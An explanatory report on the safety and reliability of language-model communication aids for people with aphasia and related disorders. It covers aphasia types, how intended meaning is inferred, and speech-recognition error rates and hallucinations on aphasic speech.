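# Language models as communication aids for people with aphasia and other communication disorders: safety and reliability

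## Communication disorders and how a language-model aid works

Aphasia is a language disorder caused by brain damage, most often from a stroke. It can affect speaking, understanding, reading and writing. Around one in three stroke survivors have it, according to *Exploring the Effectiveness of Technology‐Based Interventions in Aphasia Rehabilitation* (Alhejji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). Some researchers now build communication aids for people with aphasia using large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These aids turn broken speech into fluent sentences.

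A language-model aid could reverse what a person means. *Reconstructing impaired language using generative AI for people with aphasia* (Adikari, Alahakoon and colleagues, 2025) lists such a reversal among the possible misinterpretations of its system. A person who means "I don't feel good" says "I don't feel" followed by a wrong word, and the system produces "I feel good." If a patient answered a nurse this way and the aid spoke its version aloud, the nurse would hear a clear, grammatical answer and have no particular reason to doubt it.

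### What each disorder leaves intact

People with communication disorders other than aphasia, such as dysarthria and apraxia of speech, also use such aids. Dysarthria is unclear speech caused by weak or poorly controlled muscles. It is common in Parkinson's disease and multiple sclerosis, and after a stroke. In apraxia of speech, the muscles work, but the brain cannot reliably plan the movements that turn a word into sounds. People with apraxia alone know the words they want and can usually still write them, according to Stony Brook Medicine.

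Neither condition by itself damages language. *Dysarthria in Adults*, a reference page from the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association (ASHA), compares all three disorders and lists language processing deficits under aphasia only. This difference matters for design because a typical language-model aid shows a sentence on a screen and waits for the speaker to confirm or reject it. Someone with dysarthria alone can read the sentence and object to it, but someone with aphasia may misread it or follow only part of it.

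The disorders overlap. ASHA's *Acquired Apraxia of Speech* describes apraxia as commonly occurring with both aphasia and dysarthria, and ASHA estimates that 22% to 58% of people with acute stroke have dysarthria. A listener who hears slurred speech after a stroke therefore learns very little about whether the speaker can still read.

### Types of aphasia and their errors

Clinicians first divide aphasia into nonfluent and fluent forms. People with Broca's aphasia, the best-known nonfluent type, speak in short, effortful phrases that leave out small grammatical words. NIDCD's *Aphasia*, a guide from the US National Institute on Deafness and Other Communication Disorders, gives the example "Walk dog," meaning "I will take the dog for a walk." The same two words could also be a request for someone else to walk the dog. People with Broca's aphasia generally understand more than they can say,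 though they usually have some difficulty understanding, and they tend to know when they have made a mistake in speaking.

People with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently, but much of what they say makes no sense. NIDCD's sample begins, "You know that smoodle pinkered, and that I want to get him round". They also have trouble understanding speech, including their own. In a set of teaching cases for clinicians, Holland, Fromm and colleagues note that these speakers cannot effectively monitor what they produce. One man in these cases scored 58 out of 60 on yes/no questions but only 18 out of 80 on commands with several parts. A visitor who asked him simple questions could easily overestimate how much he understood.

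People with conduction aphasia also speak fluently, but they have far more trouble repeating words than their free speech would suggest. They frequently make sound errors, such as "comicate" for "complicate", and often try a word several times. Jerry, another of the teaching cases, struggled with "startling", continued his story, then returned to the word and got it right. Most people with this type notice their errors, but asking them to repeat a model's sentence aloud would be a poor way to check it, because repetition is especially hard for them.

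Anomic aphasia is usually milder. Its main feature is trouble finding words, and understanding is normally close to intact. One speaker retelling Cinderella said "the lady who comes and gives the wishes", evidently meaning the fairy godmother. Global aphasia, at the other extreme, severely impairs both speech and understanding. A speech sample may contain only one repeated word or stock phrase, or no words at all, which leaves a language model almost nothing to work from.

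These labels are less precise than they appear. Holland and colleagues describe Ted, whose fluency even experienced clinicians found hard to rate. He would be classified as having Broca's aphasia with a fluency rating of 4, but anomic aphasia with a rating of 5. Any study that reports results by aphasia type is subject to some of this uncertainty.

Some errors occur in more than one type of aphasia. A paraphasia is a wrong word or sound in place of the intended one, such as "mother" for "father" or "buther" for "butter". A neologism is an invented word, and a listener may or may not be able to work out which word the speaker meant. AphasiaBank's *Examples*, a glossary with video clips, usually classes a non-word as a neologism if it shares fewer than roughly half its sounds with the intended word. Barry's "my shooed was ressle" contains two neologisms within a normal English sentence structure.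 Circumlocution is talking around a missing word, as the Cinderella speaker did.

A paraphasia that is a real word is harder to detect than a neologism. If a man who saw his father says "I saw my mother yesterday", the sentence itself is flawless, so nothing in it would prompt software to correct it. Many of the speakers in the teaching cases had particular difficulty with words that carry gender (he, she, brother, sister), so such errors are not rare.

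### The severity score

The Western Aphasia Battery is the most commonly used aphasia test in the US, according to *The Aphasia Recovery Cohort, an open-source chronic stroke repository*. Its summary score, the Aphasia Quotient, runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores indicating more severe aphasia. *Prediction of Aphasia Severity in Patients with Stroke Using Diffusion Tensor Imaging* describes the calculation, in which spontaneous speech is worth up to 20 points, comprehension, repetition and naming are worth up to 10 each, and the total is doubled. *A feasibility randomised waitlist-controlled trial of a personalised multi-level language treatment* classes scores of 0–25 as very severe, 26–50 as severe, 51–75 as moderate and 76 or more as mild. Scores of 93.8 or above count as non-aphasic.

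*Audiovisual integration of speech in a patient with Broca's Aphasia* includes a patient with Wernicke's aphasia who scored 14 for spontaneous speech. His other raw marks, scaled to ten, were 6.7 for comprehension, 4.8 for repetition and 6.4 for naming. The four scores total 31.9, which doubles to 63.8 and rounds to the published score of 64.

Helen, one of the teaching cases of conduction aphasia, had a quotient of 60.5, slightly worse than his, yet she scored 9.75 out of 10 for comprehension. She lost most of her points on repetition and speech. The two would be very different users of an aid that relies on the speaker to catch mistakes, but their similar quotients don't show this. The Aphasia Quotient also leaves out reading. *Structural Characteristic of the Arcuate Fasciculus in Patients with Fluent Aphasia* explains that reading and writing count toward a separate language quotient.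 A study that reports only the Aphasia Quotient has therefore not measured reading, the ability people most need to confirm text on a screen.

### What older aids offer

Communication aids, known clinically as augmentative and alternative communication (AAC), long predate language models. With the simplest, the user points to pictures, letters, words or phrases on a board. Electronic devices store whole phrases and speak them at a touch. Word prediction suggests completions while the user types.

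Conventional communication aids all have limits. Al-Tamimi, Andrews and colleagues (2026) observe in *R-SPEAK, an AI-Based Smartphone App to Enhance Communication* that word and picture grids often have a small vocabulary and that a clinician or carer must program them in advance. Such a grid may let someone ask for water, but it will not let them tell an anecdote or express a disagreement. Typing does not help the many people whose aphasia also affects writing, and word prediction is of little use to someone who cannot start the word or pick it from a list. One therapist in the same study also suspected that older devices carry a stigma.

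People with aphasia face considerable difficulty without better aids. The wife of a 62-year-old man with aphasia told researchers that he wanted to order a meal or go up to the bar without her. When he tried, people sometimes got confused, which led to embarrassment and stress. A picture board does have the advantage of adding no words of its own, although its user may point to the wrong picture.

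### From recording to synthetic speech

With a language-model aid, the user does not have to find, spell or store the words beforehand. Designs differ, but the R-SPEAK smartphone app follows the basic pattern.

The aid starts with a recording, which the user switches on and off. If it records only sound, it misses gestures. When an interviewer asked Barry what he had done to get better, he answered "Walking" and gestured towards his throat and mouth. The interviewer could see that he might mean something else, perhaps talking. A microphone would pick up only "walking", a real word that fits the question.

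Speech recognition then converts the recording into text. Most recognisers are trained on unimpaired speech and are much less accurate on impaired speech. A plain transcript also omits intonation, which can be the only difference between a question and a statement.

Next, the software assembles a prompt, the written instruction for the language model. It contains the transcript and usually what the communication partner (the person on the other side of the conversation) has just said. It may also describe how aphasic speech differs from typical speech. Adikari and colleagues added five worked corrections for each type of error and kept the last six utterances of the conversation in memory. They started from human transcripts instead of a recogniser's output, and replaced the wrong words with a marker. The model relies heavily on context to interpret what the speaker means. "Walk dog" is probably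 a plan if the partner has just asked "What are your plans this afternoon?", but probably a request if the question was "Can I do anything for you?" Relying on context can also lead the model to change an unusual answer into a more usual one.

The model then writes one or more candidate sentences. It builds each sentence by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, generally with a little randomness, so the same recording can produce a different sentence on a second attempt. The user reads the candidates and picks one, edits it or rejects them all. If there is only one candidate, the choice is yes or no. All this has to happen quickly, because the gaps between turns in ordinary conversation last a few hundred milliseconds.

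Finally, a synthetic voice, in some designs modelled on the user's own, speaks the chosen sentence. The spoken sentence omits the user's hesitations and does not show which words the user said and which the model supplied.

### Five degrees of intervention

How much the model supplies varies greatly between tools, and even between settings of one tool. The first part of an utterance from Adikari and colleagues can illustrate the range. The speaker talks about reading and about making something, and the transcript has error markers in place of two words. Human annotators filled the gaps with "paragraph" and "sentence".

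| Degree of intervention | Result | What the software changes |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim transcription | "I I read [unclear]. And and then I can make [unclear]." | Nothing, if recognition is accurate |
| Removal of fillers and repeats | "I read [unclear]. And then I can make [unclear]." | Deletes words |
| Repair of single words | "I read paragraph. And then I can make sentence." | Supplies two nouns |
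| Reconstruction of a sentence | "I read books and then I can make notes" | Supplies nouns and recasts the whole |
| Composition from keywords ("read", "sentence") | "I've been practising my reading, and I can write sentences again." | Supplies nearly everything |

The reconstruction is the opening of the language model's real output, the repair uses the annotators' words, and the composition is an invented illustration. The reconstruction reads well, but it changes what sounds like a language exercise into reading books and taking notes. The composition goes further and adds a recovery ("again") that is in neither keyword.

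Risk generally rises down the table, but even the upper rows, such as deleting repeats, carry some. Gloria, a woman with Broca's aphasia, used the words "dancing, dancing, dancing" when telling the Cinderella story. Holland and colleagues treat such repetition as one of her devices for communicating, so a filter that left a single "dancing" would remove part of what she conveyed. Need also rises down the table. A person with mild anomic aphasia may want one missing noun, but a tidy transcript does nothing for someone who can produce only two words.

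### AphasiaBank

Much of the research on these tools relies on AphasiaBank, a shared collection of recorded interviews and other language samples that Brian MacWhinney and Audrey Holland set up at Carnegie Mellon University with funding awarded in 2007. It has about 1,500 members, and more than 500 publications, presentations and theses have drawn on its data and methods, according to Fromm and MacWhinney's *AphasiaBank* (2026). Its standard English section covers 476 people with aphasia from sites in the United States and Canada, according to AphasiaBank's *English PWA Protocol Data*. Researchers, teachers and clinicians can access the collection with a password.

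In a standard session, the interviewer invites the person to talk freely, for instance about the stroke and recovery. The person then describes pictures, retells Cinderella and explains a procedure such as making a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. Transcribers link the text to the video and code the errors, adding the intended word where they believe they can identify it. This coding makes the archive useful to developers because it gives them both the sentence as spoken and a reference, the version treated as correct when scoring a model. Adikari and colleagues used 1,982 utterances by 180 speakers, all from the free-talk portion. Al-Tamimi and colleagues used 30 question-and-answer pairs.

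The archive is overwhelmingly in English. The standard tasks proved too hard for people with severe aphasia, so its creators devised a separate protocol, built around pictures of famous people, in which participants can respond with gestures, drawing or singing. Under the standard protocol, interviewers are also instructed not to give cues, which keeps the samples comparable but removes the help that a spouse or friend would normally offer mid-sentence. Good results on this material therefore show how a model performs mainly with English speakers who can complete the tasks and are talking to an interviewer who doesn't give cues.

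## What intended meaning is and how anyone can know it

AphasiaBank's transcribers can hear what a person said, but they have to work out what the person meant, which can be completely different. A 75-year-old woman with aphasia, interviewed for *Design Probes for AI-Driven AAC* (Mao, Lee and colleagues, 2025), recalled, "I wanted to meet on Wednesday, but I ended up saying Monday." She said she is afraid of such mistakes and feels guilty about them.

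She said "Monday" but meant Wednesday, and anyone listening would have thought she meant Monday. A speech recogniser that transcribed "Monday" would have been correct, but the other person would still have turned up on the wrong day.

The philosopher Paul Grice's *Meaning* (1957) gives a well-known account of this gap. On his view, what a speaker means depends on the effect the speaker intends to have on an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. The woman meant Wednesday because that was the day she was trying to get across, even though "Monday" is the word for a different day.

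Grice's account also helps determine how much detail a correct reconstruction needs. Someone who says "Walk dog" intends either to announce a plan or to make a request, and a listener who picks the wrong one has misunderstood. But the speaker may never have chosen between "take the dog for a walk" and "walk the dog". A reconstruction can therefore be right even if it uses words the speaker never had in mind. Several sentences may be equally right, which scoring a model against one reference sentence ignores.

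### Three standards of correctness

The only evidence that the woman meant Wednesday is that she later said so. The speaker's own confirmation is the natural standard, since nobody else has direct access to the intention. Speakers can confirm a word even when they cannot produce it. One man in the same study showed how he searches for "glass" by calling it "a drink, but not a drink", and he recognised the word when it came. On another occasion he said "sheet", realised it was wrong, and also rejected "seat", "blanket" and "pillow". He still had not found his word after five minutes.

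A 46-year-old man in the study said that after repeated failed attempts to get something across, he gives up or agrees with other people even when it isn't what he meant. He rated himself as having no difficulty with listening, so he probably understands what he is agreeing to. An aid that treated his "yes" as proof of what he meant could record a wrong sentence as correct.

A person can also sincerely say "yes" to a sentence she has misunderstood. In *Noisy-channel language comprehension in aphasia*, Ryskin, Gibson and Kiran (2025) tested 28 people with aphasia and 19 people of similar age without it. Participants read sentences such as "The mother gave the candle the daughter" and were asked whether the daughter received something. The literal answer is no, because the candle received the daughter. Although participants could reread the sentence as often as they liked, those with aphasia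 were more likely to answer as if it said "The mother gave the candle to the daughter", even after the researchers allowed for guessing. Someone checking a model's sentence could likewise approve it because she misread it as the sentence she expected.

A speaker's "no" should usually carry more weight than a "yes". Misreading the sentence can cause either answer, but someone who is tired of trying may accept a wrong sentence and has little reason to reject a correct one.

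A familiar partner's judgement is another possible guide to what someone means. The man who sometimes agrees when he means something else once wanted sugar and could not find the word. He said "coffee", and his mother understood. She could draw on years of knowing what he likes and how he talks. A stranger would probably have brought him coffee, since that is a sensible request.

That knowledge can also mislead her. If he says "coffee" and does want coffee, his mother may bring sugar because she has learned that "coffee" can mean sugar. She is also likely to do worse with messages she has no reason to expect, such as a complaint about something she does for him. She finds out what he needs by questioning him repeatedly, and if he agrees once he has given up, his agreement does not independently confirm her guess.

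In research, the reference often comes from trained annotators who have never met the speaker. Salem, Gale and colleagues (2023), in *Automating Intended Target Identification for Paraphasias in Discourse*, had five student assistants watch recordings of people with aphasia retelling Cinderella and identify the intended word for each paraphasia. Three of them judged each error independently. They could hear the wrong word and see any gestures, and they knew the plot, but they still often disagreed. Among the errors for which the team eventually settled on a target, agreement averaged 76.8%, and the three judges were not unanimous on half of them.

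A speech and language therapist resolved the disagreements. When several words were plausible, the therapist could favour one that the speaker had used earlier or one that was more common in that context. The second rule is reasonable, but it biases the reference towards common words. If the speaker meant a less common word and the reference contains the common one, the scoring will mark a model's correct guess as wrong and the common word as right. A reference written by another model would be even less direct evidence of what the speaker meant.

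### Errors with no known target

TalkBank's *Tools for Analyzing Talk*, the manual behind AphasiaBank's error codes, separates errors whose target is known from errors whose target is unknown. The target is known when a speaker says "mother" for "father" or "comb" for "umbrella". In "I go wolf", "wolf" is a real word, but the transcriber cannot tell what it stands for. The manual divides neologisms in the same way. Their targets are unknown more often than not, according to the textbook chapter *Speaking and its disorders in adults*.

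Sometimes the speaker supplies the intended word, so the annotator doesn't have to guess. In one of the TalkBank manual's examples, a person says "it's a little dog" and then corrects "dog" to "cat". At the other extreme, most of the grammar is missing, or the speech is jargon, which is fluent but largely meaningless. The manual advises that it is often best to mark such utterances as ungrammatical without guessing the missing words. A reconstruction tool has to guess because its user, unlike a transcriber, needs a sentence, for example to order lunch.

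If no one knows which word a speaker intended, a model's guess can't be scored, so accuracy figures can't cover that error. Salem and colleagues started with 3,119 word errors and could not settle on the intended word for 630 of them, about a fifth. They excluded these and tested a language model on the remaining 2,489, replacing each wrong word with a blank. The model's first guess matched the annotators' word 50.7% of the time.

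If the model had been run on all 3,119 errors, its accuracy could have been anywhere from 40%, if all 630 extra guesses were wrong, to 61%, if all were right. Nobody could know where in that range it fell, and the range assumes that the annotators were right about the other 2,489. Accuracy figures therefore describe only errors that a careful human listener could already interpret, while people may need an aid most for errors that such a listener couldn't.

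Disagreement between annotators also makes the remaining scores hard to interpret. The model matched 63.7% of the targets on which all the human judges agreed, but only 37.6% of the rest. The second group was probably harder, but some of its references may also have been wrong, and the scores don't show how much each contributed to the gap.

In one part of the study, the researchers did know the correct answers for certain. They took Cinderella retellings by people without aphasia, blanked out ordinary words and had a model restore them. The model found the word the person had said 58.0% of the time, although the speech was fluent and the model had been trained on other retellings of the same story.

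### Combining words and context

Anyone who guesses at an intended meaning has two questions to weigh. How likely is the speaker to produce these words if they mean a particular thing? And how likely are they to mean that thing in this situation at all? Bayes' rule combines the answers:

P(meaning | utterance, context) ∝ P(utterance | meaning) × P(meaning | context)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". The last term is the prior, the probability of a meaning before anyone speaks. The term before it is the likelihood, which accounts for slips of the tongue and other errors. The probability of each meaning is the product of its two terms divided by the sum of these products for all possible meanings. Ryskin and colleagues use a version of this rule to describe how people interpret sentences that may contain errors.

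The likelihood matters because one utterance can come from several intentions. *Comprehenders' Error Correction Mechanisms Are Finely Calibrated to Language Production Statistics* gives the example "The gift for the children are under the bed". The speaker could have meant one gift or several, for one child or several, and each of the four possible grammatical sentences would require a different slip. A listener has to judge how often people make each kind of slip. People with aphasia can make them at very different rates from other speakers, and the rates vary from person to person.

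The Monday case shows how the rule works, using the illustrative numbers below. The rest of the prior belongs to other days, and the example assumes that the speaker never says "Monday" when they mean one of those.

| What the model knows | Intended day | Prior | Chance of saying "Monday" | Product | Probability after hearing "Monday" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about her plans | Monday | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.270 | 96% |
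| Nothing about her plans | Wednesday | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 4% |
| She usually meets this friend on Wednesdays | Monday | 0.05 | 0.9 | 0.045 | 36% |
| She usually meets this friend on Wednesdays | Wednesday | 0.80 | 0.1 | 0.080 | 64% |

Without information about her plans, the model assigns Monday a probability of 96% and gets her meaning wrong. The inference is still sound, because out of 1,000 people in this situation, 270 would say "Monday" and mean it, and only 10 would, like her, say it while meaning Wednesday.

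If the model has information about the Wednesday meetings, it changes "Monday" to "Wednesday" and gets her meaning right. Out of 1,000 people in this second situation, 80 would say "Monday" while meaning Wednesday, and 45 would say "Monday" and mean it. Leaving the word alone produces 80 errors and changing it produces 45, so a developer who counts errors will prefer the change, even though it harms the 45 people who said the right word.

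The table describes an ideal guesser who knows all the odds, and even that guesser makes these mistakes. A real language model picks up something like both terms from its training text and the prompt, without filling in a table, and it may weigh them badly.

When speech carries little information, the model's guess depends almost entirely on the prior. If the woman manages to say only "day", which fits Monday and Wednesday equally well, a model that knows nothing about her plans will favour Monday by three to one, the same ratio as before she spoke. The less a person can say, the more the output reflects what people usually say. Similarly, the model that Salem and colleagues trained on Cinderella retellings offered "Cinderella" as its first guess 307 times, and 125 of those guesses were wrong.

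Removing clues also lowered accuracy in a later test on the same retellings. In *Intended Target Identification for Anomia Patients with Gradient-based Selective Augmentation*, Kim, Storaï and Hwang (2025) made a harder version of the test by deleting the intended word wherever it appeared in the surrounding text. Their best model's accuracy fell from 43% to 33%. GPT-4, a general-purpose model from 2023, scored 32% on the original and 31% on the harder version. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better, but they still have to rely on the prior when the speech contains no clue.

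A model that relies heavily on context is most likely to misinterpret unexpected messages. In the table, a speaker is nine times as likely to say "Monday" when she means Monday as when she means Wednesday. If she says "Monday" and means it, the model will therefore interpret her correctly only if the context makes Wednesday less than nine times as likely as Monday. Clearer speech raises that limit, and more frequent errors lower it. Yet people often speak because something has changed, for example because the meeting has moved to Monday or a tablet that used to help now makes them sick.

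### Human listeners guess too

People also fill gaps from context. In Gibson's *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood* (2017), native English speakers were more likely to turn the candle sentence into its sensible version when the speaker had a foreign accent. The proposed explanation is that listeners expect more errors from such speakers. According to FORRT's *Don't Underestimate the Benefits of Being Misunderstood*, an entry in a database of replications, a replication by Chen and colleagues (2026) found the same tendency towards speakers with language disorders. When a person with aphasia says something odd but true, a human listener may therefore mentally correct it.

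Background noise makes this worse. In *Mishearing as a Side Effect of Rational Language Comprehension in Noise*, listeners more often reported a word that suited the sentence instead of the word that was played when there was more noise. Older adults tend to rely on context more than younger adults, which matters when the listener is an elderly spouse.

So guessing from context does not by itself make a model worse than a person, but a person can use other information too. A listener in the room can see a gesture, which a model working from a transcript cannot. A listener who knows the speaker can better estimate both terms in the formula, because she knows what he tends to want and which mistakes he tends to make. When one participant in the study by Mao and colleagues wrote "I went to Balti", meaning Baltimore, the software suggested Lahore, Gilgit and Karachi. Balti is also the name of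 a people in northern Pakistan. A relative who knew where he had been would have understood him without any suggestions.

A listener can also ask what the speaker means or suggest a word. The husband of the woman who said "Monday" helps her by asking questions such as "Do you mean chicken?" Another participant kept repeating "grad" until someone offered "graduation", which was the word she wanted. With this kind of help, conversation can succeed even when the speaker's language is severely impaired. AphasiaBank's video examples include a successful exchange with a speaker whose language is full of neologisms and jargon, and another with one who can say very little.

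Strangers have fewer of these advantages, and some don't use the ones they have. The same woman said that people sometimes turn around and leave. Without a model's guess, someone in her position may have no conversation with a stranger.

Designers can give a model some of what a familiar listener has by adding a camera, a record of the user's past corrections, or the ability to ask questions. *Do LLMs Reliably Identify Correct Information Units in Aphasic Discourse?* (2026), a paper on scoring how informative aphasic speech is, considers a language model unlikely ever to be familiar with a person's way of speaking, though a treating clinician often is. That seems too pessimistic for an aid that one person uses every day.

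It is hard to decide when an aid should ask the speaker what they meant. If the model assigns 64% to Wednesday and 36% to Monday, there is an obvious reason to show both days and let the speaker choose, but there is almost no reason to do so if it assigns 96% to Monday. An aid that asked only when the model's confidence was low would therefore not have asked the woman which day she meant.

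## Errors in recognising impaired speech

In the Monday example, the language model at least worked from the word the woman had said. When an aid starts from a recording, its speech recogniser can transcribe a word the person neither said nor meant, and the language model then builds a sentence around that word.

### Word error rate

Researchers usually score recognisers by word error rate. They line up the output with a reference transcript, count the differences and divide by the length of the reference:

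WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of substitutions (a different word), D the number of deletions (a missing word) and I the number of insertions (an extra word). N is the number of words in the reference. A recogniser that inserts enough extra words can have a word error rate above 100%.

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) gives an example of how transcripts with equal scores can contain very different errors. The speaker says the four words "I was at home", and each possible transcript contains one mistake.

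| Transcript | Error | Calculation | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| "He was at home" | One substitution | (1 + 0 + 0) / 4 | 25% |
| "I was home" | One deletion | (0 + 1 + 0) / 4 | 25% |
| "I was not at home" | One insertion | (0 + 0 + 1) / 4 | 25% |

The deletion is harmless. The substitution puts the wrong person at home, and the insertion reverses the meaning.

A transcript with several errors can also do less harm than a transcript with one. In an example from *WER is Unaware* (2025), a doctor asks about nausea and the patient says he has "been feeling fine". The recogniser transcribes this as "it's sitting fine", which raises the error rate, but a clinician took the same meaning from both versions.

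Only a minority of recognition errors seem to be harmless. Harrington and colleagues tested a speech recogniser on 13 young men with regional British accents talking in a quiet room. None had been chosen for a speech impairment. About 10% of the transcript was wrong. Most of the substitutions changed the meaning, and most sounded like what the man had said, as when "music or radio" became "music already".

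### Six commercial services and aphasia

*Addressing Auditing Pitfalls in Automatic Speech Recognition Technologies* (Mei, Choi and colleagues, 2026) compared speech recognition services from Amazon, AssemblyAI, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Rev AI on AphasiaBank interviews. The study used 4,342 segments from 321 people with aphasia and 1,843 segments from a control group of 216 people without it. A segment was normally everything the person said between two turns by the interviewer. Segments averaged 27 words in 39 seconds for people with aphasia and 100 words in 71 seconds for the control group.

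All six services transcribed speakers with aphasia less accurately than the control group, with average word error rates of 15% and 7%. Rev AI did best, with 12% and 6%, while Microsoft's rates were 17% and 9%.

These averages give long segments more weight than short ones. An average that counts every segment equally is more relevant to someone who uses an aid to make one request at a time. By that measure, the error rates for aphasia range from 19% for Rev AI to 26% for Microsoft.

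Results also varied widely by type of aphasia:

| Group | Speakers | Segments | Average word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 216 | 1,843 | 7% |
| Anomic | 98 | 1,454 | 11.7% |
| Conduction | 32 | 655 | 15.9% |
| Wernicke's | 19 | 230 | 17.8% |
| Broca's | 89 | 1,058 | 21.5% |
| Global | 12 | 97 | 30.5% |

If errors in each word were independent, a five-word sentence would be transcribed correctly about 70% of the time for the control group, 54% for anomic aphasia and 16% for global aphasia. Errors tend to cluster, so the actual rates are probably higher, but a person with global aphasia would still see many wrong transcripts.

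The best recogniser for one person may be a poor choice for another. OpenAI's Whisper came third of the six for anomic aphasia and last for global aphasia. The figures for global aphasia come from only 12 people, so that ranking could easily change with a larger group.

Factors other than aphasia explain part of the gap between the groups. When Mei and colleagues compared segments matched for word count, background noise and the speaker's age, gender, race and education, the gap shrank to between about 1 and 5 percentage points but remained statistically significant. However, matching on word count selects for people with aphasia who can talk at length, and only 10 segments of global aphasia were left, so the smaller gap describes the people who least need an aid. In a separate analysis of the full data, the expected error rate was about 5 percentage points higher for African American speakers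 than for white speakers, other things being equal.

### What people with aphasia want in a transcript

A word error rate also depends on what the transcript is supposed to contain. One speaker in the study began, "H- h- he he wanted to, they were um, ball", before saying "having a ball". A transcript could keep all of this or remove the fillers, word fragments and repetitions.

The researchers consulted seven people with aphasia from a conversation group at Boston University. Five used speech recognition often or frequently. Five said it worked moderately well for them, one said very well and one said not well at all. All six who answered a further question about transcript style chose the most heavily cleaned version, "He wanted to, they were having a ball", because they felt it came closest to what they had intended to say. Some participants thought rougher transcripts could be useful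 as a record of progress in therapy.

Six people from one group can't represent everyone with aphasia. They chose among versions that only deleted words, so their answers don't show whether they would accept words added by a model. Cleaning transcripts may also help language models process them, since *Mind the Pause* (2026) found that the models answer questions and translate less accurately when a transcript contains hesitations and false starts.

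Transcription style greatly affects the scores. Rev AI leaves out fillers and fragments, so its average error rate on aphasic speech was 78% against a reference transcript that kept them, but fell to 20% once the researchers removed the fillers. Whisper scored better than Amazon's service on lightly cleaned text but worse on heavily cleaned text. Mei and colleagues' main results, including those in the table above, use the style that the six people preferred.

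### Speech the scores leave out

The study appeared in 2026, but the researchers collected the transcripts in October 2023, and Google has since released two newer versions of the model they tested. The figures are best read as evidence of a gap between groups and between types of aphasia, not as the current error rate of any product.

These figures also come from unusually easy aphasic speech. The team dropped every segment that contained an unintelligible word, including any non-word that ordinary spelling could not represent, and every segment with fewer than four words, such as "Walk dog". People with severe aphasia often speak in these ways. Excluding such non-words probably helped lower the 17.8% figure for Wernicke's aphasia.

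When speech is unintelligible, a recogniser may write a guess without marking it as one. Harrington's team could not make out 69 stretches of speech. The recogniser produced words for 57 of them and omitted the other 12 without marking a gap. The speakers had no aphasia, but the same behaviour would turn a neologism into an ordinary word, and the language model would receive that word with no sign that it was uncertain.

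Error rates also depend on the speech recogniser's settings. Microsoft's default mode stopped transcribing at long pauses and had an error rate of 79%, so the researchers switched to a mode that keeps transcribing after a pause. Developers who test only with fluent speakers might never discover this problem.

Kollapally and Akes (2025) reached a similar conclusion in a smaller comparison, *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition for Aphasia*, which judged four recognisers from a speech and language therapist's point of view. The best had a median word error rate of about 21%, according to *Task-Dependent Linguistic Measures in Aphasia Discourse* (2026), and all four produced too few verbs. A missing verb is serious when the speaker has produced only two or three content words, because "tablet" without a verb could be part of a request for one or a complaint about having taken one.

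### Hallucinations and pauses

A recogniser can also produce words that match nothing in the recording. These hallucinations differ from mishearings such as "already" for "or radio", where the wrong words sound like the right ones.

Many modern recognisers write a transcript piece by piece, choosing each piece based on the sound and the text so far. When the sound carries little information, as in a pause, the choice depends mostly on which words usually come next. A language model has the same difficulty when it has to rely on its prior expectations.

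In *Probing and Mitigating Hallucinations in Speech-augmented Language Models for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Yan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found evidence that a recogniser they had built around a small language model hallucinated because it relied too little on the audio. They examined its attention weights, which control how strongly each part of the input affects the next word. For hallucinated words, nearly all the weight was on text rather than audio. When they redesigned the recogniser to make more use of the audio, hallucinations fell sharply. Larger versions of the new design made fewer errors overall but hallucinated more. They tested only clearly read speech, so the results don't show how often aphasic speech triggers this problem.

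Hallucination in transcripts of aphasic speech first became prominent with an older version of Whisper. In *Careless Whisper*, Koenecke, Choi and colleagues (2024) ran 13,140 short AphasiaBank segments through it in April and May 2023. They looked for text that changed from one run to the next, then checked it by hand. They found hallucinations in 187 segments (1.4%), with a rate of 1.7% for people with aphasia and 1.2% for the control group.

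One speaker said "pick the bread and peanut butter", and Whisper added, "In a large mixing bowl, combine the softened butter." Koenecke and colleagues classed 38% of the hallucinated transcripts as harmful because they invented relatives, illnesses or acts of violence, or imitated an authority, for instance by linking to a website. Their method missed any hallucination that was the same in both transcriptions of a recording, so the true rate of hallucination was probably higher.

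In December 2023, the researchers reran the 187 segments on which Whisper had hallucinated. Only 12 still produced hallucinations, nine of which were recordings of people with aphasia. They attributed the improvement to an update in late November.

The newer count by Mei and colleagues comes from transcripts made before that update. They confirmed hallucinations in 56 segments, 53 of them from speakers with aphasia, and found them only in Whisper's transcripts. That is at least 1.2% of the aphasia segments and 0.2% of the control segments. However, the team reviewed by hand only the 1,198 files with the most extreme scores, and aphasic speech is more likely to score badly for reasons other than hallucination. Some of the difference between the groups may therefore come from how the team chose which files to review.

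Most of these hallucinations would be easy to spot. Text in other languages appeared in 35 of the 56 files, and video captions or website text in 16. Only two hallucinations continued the person's sentence plausibly. This kind is the most worrying for a communication aid, because the text would give neither the language model nor a listener any sign of an error.

Long pauses are common in aphasia, and both research teams found more hallucinations in recordings with a larger share of silence. In the 2023 data, silence and other non-speech made up 41% of the average aphasia segment and 15% of the average control segment. Within the aphasia group, though, the share was only slightly higher in segments with hallucinations (42.4%) than in those without (40.6%).

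Mei and colleagues altered 241 recordings in several ways and ran them through Whisper again in February 2024. Ten seconds of extra silence at the start did not significantly increase hallucinations, but loud noise throughout did, as did cutting the recording off before the speaker had finished. When a recording was cut off, Whisper tended to add a word or two that seemed to complete the sentence. The first result complicates the explanation that silence causes hallucinations, but it does not rule out an effect of pauses, because silence at the start may not act like a pause in the middle of a sentence.

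The result for shortened recordings applies to communication aids because someone with aphasia may pause for several seconds to search for a word. If the software treats the pause as the end of the turn, it cuts the recording off in the same way, and the recogniser may then supply the missing word. An aid that lets the user decide when to stop recording, as R-SPEAK does, avoids this.

### Recognisers since Whisper's early versions

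Speech recognisers have become very accurate on typical speech. Harrington and colleagues report that the leading systems now average an error rate of about 4.4% on a public leaderboard. These systems still hallucinate, and the problem is no longer confined to Whisper.

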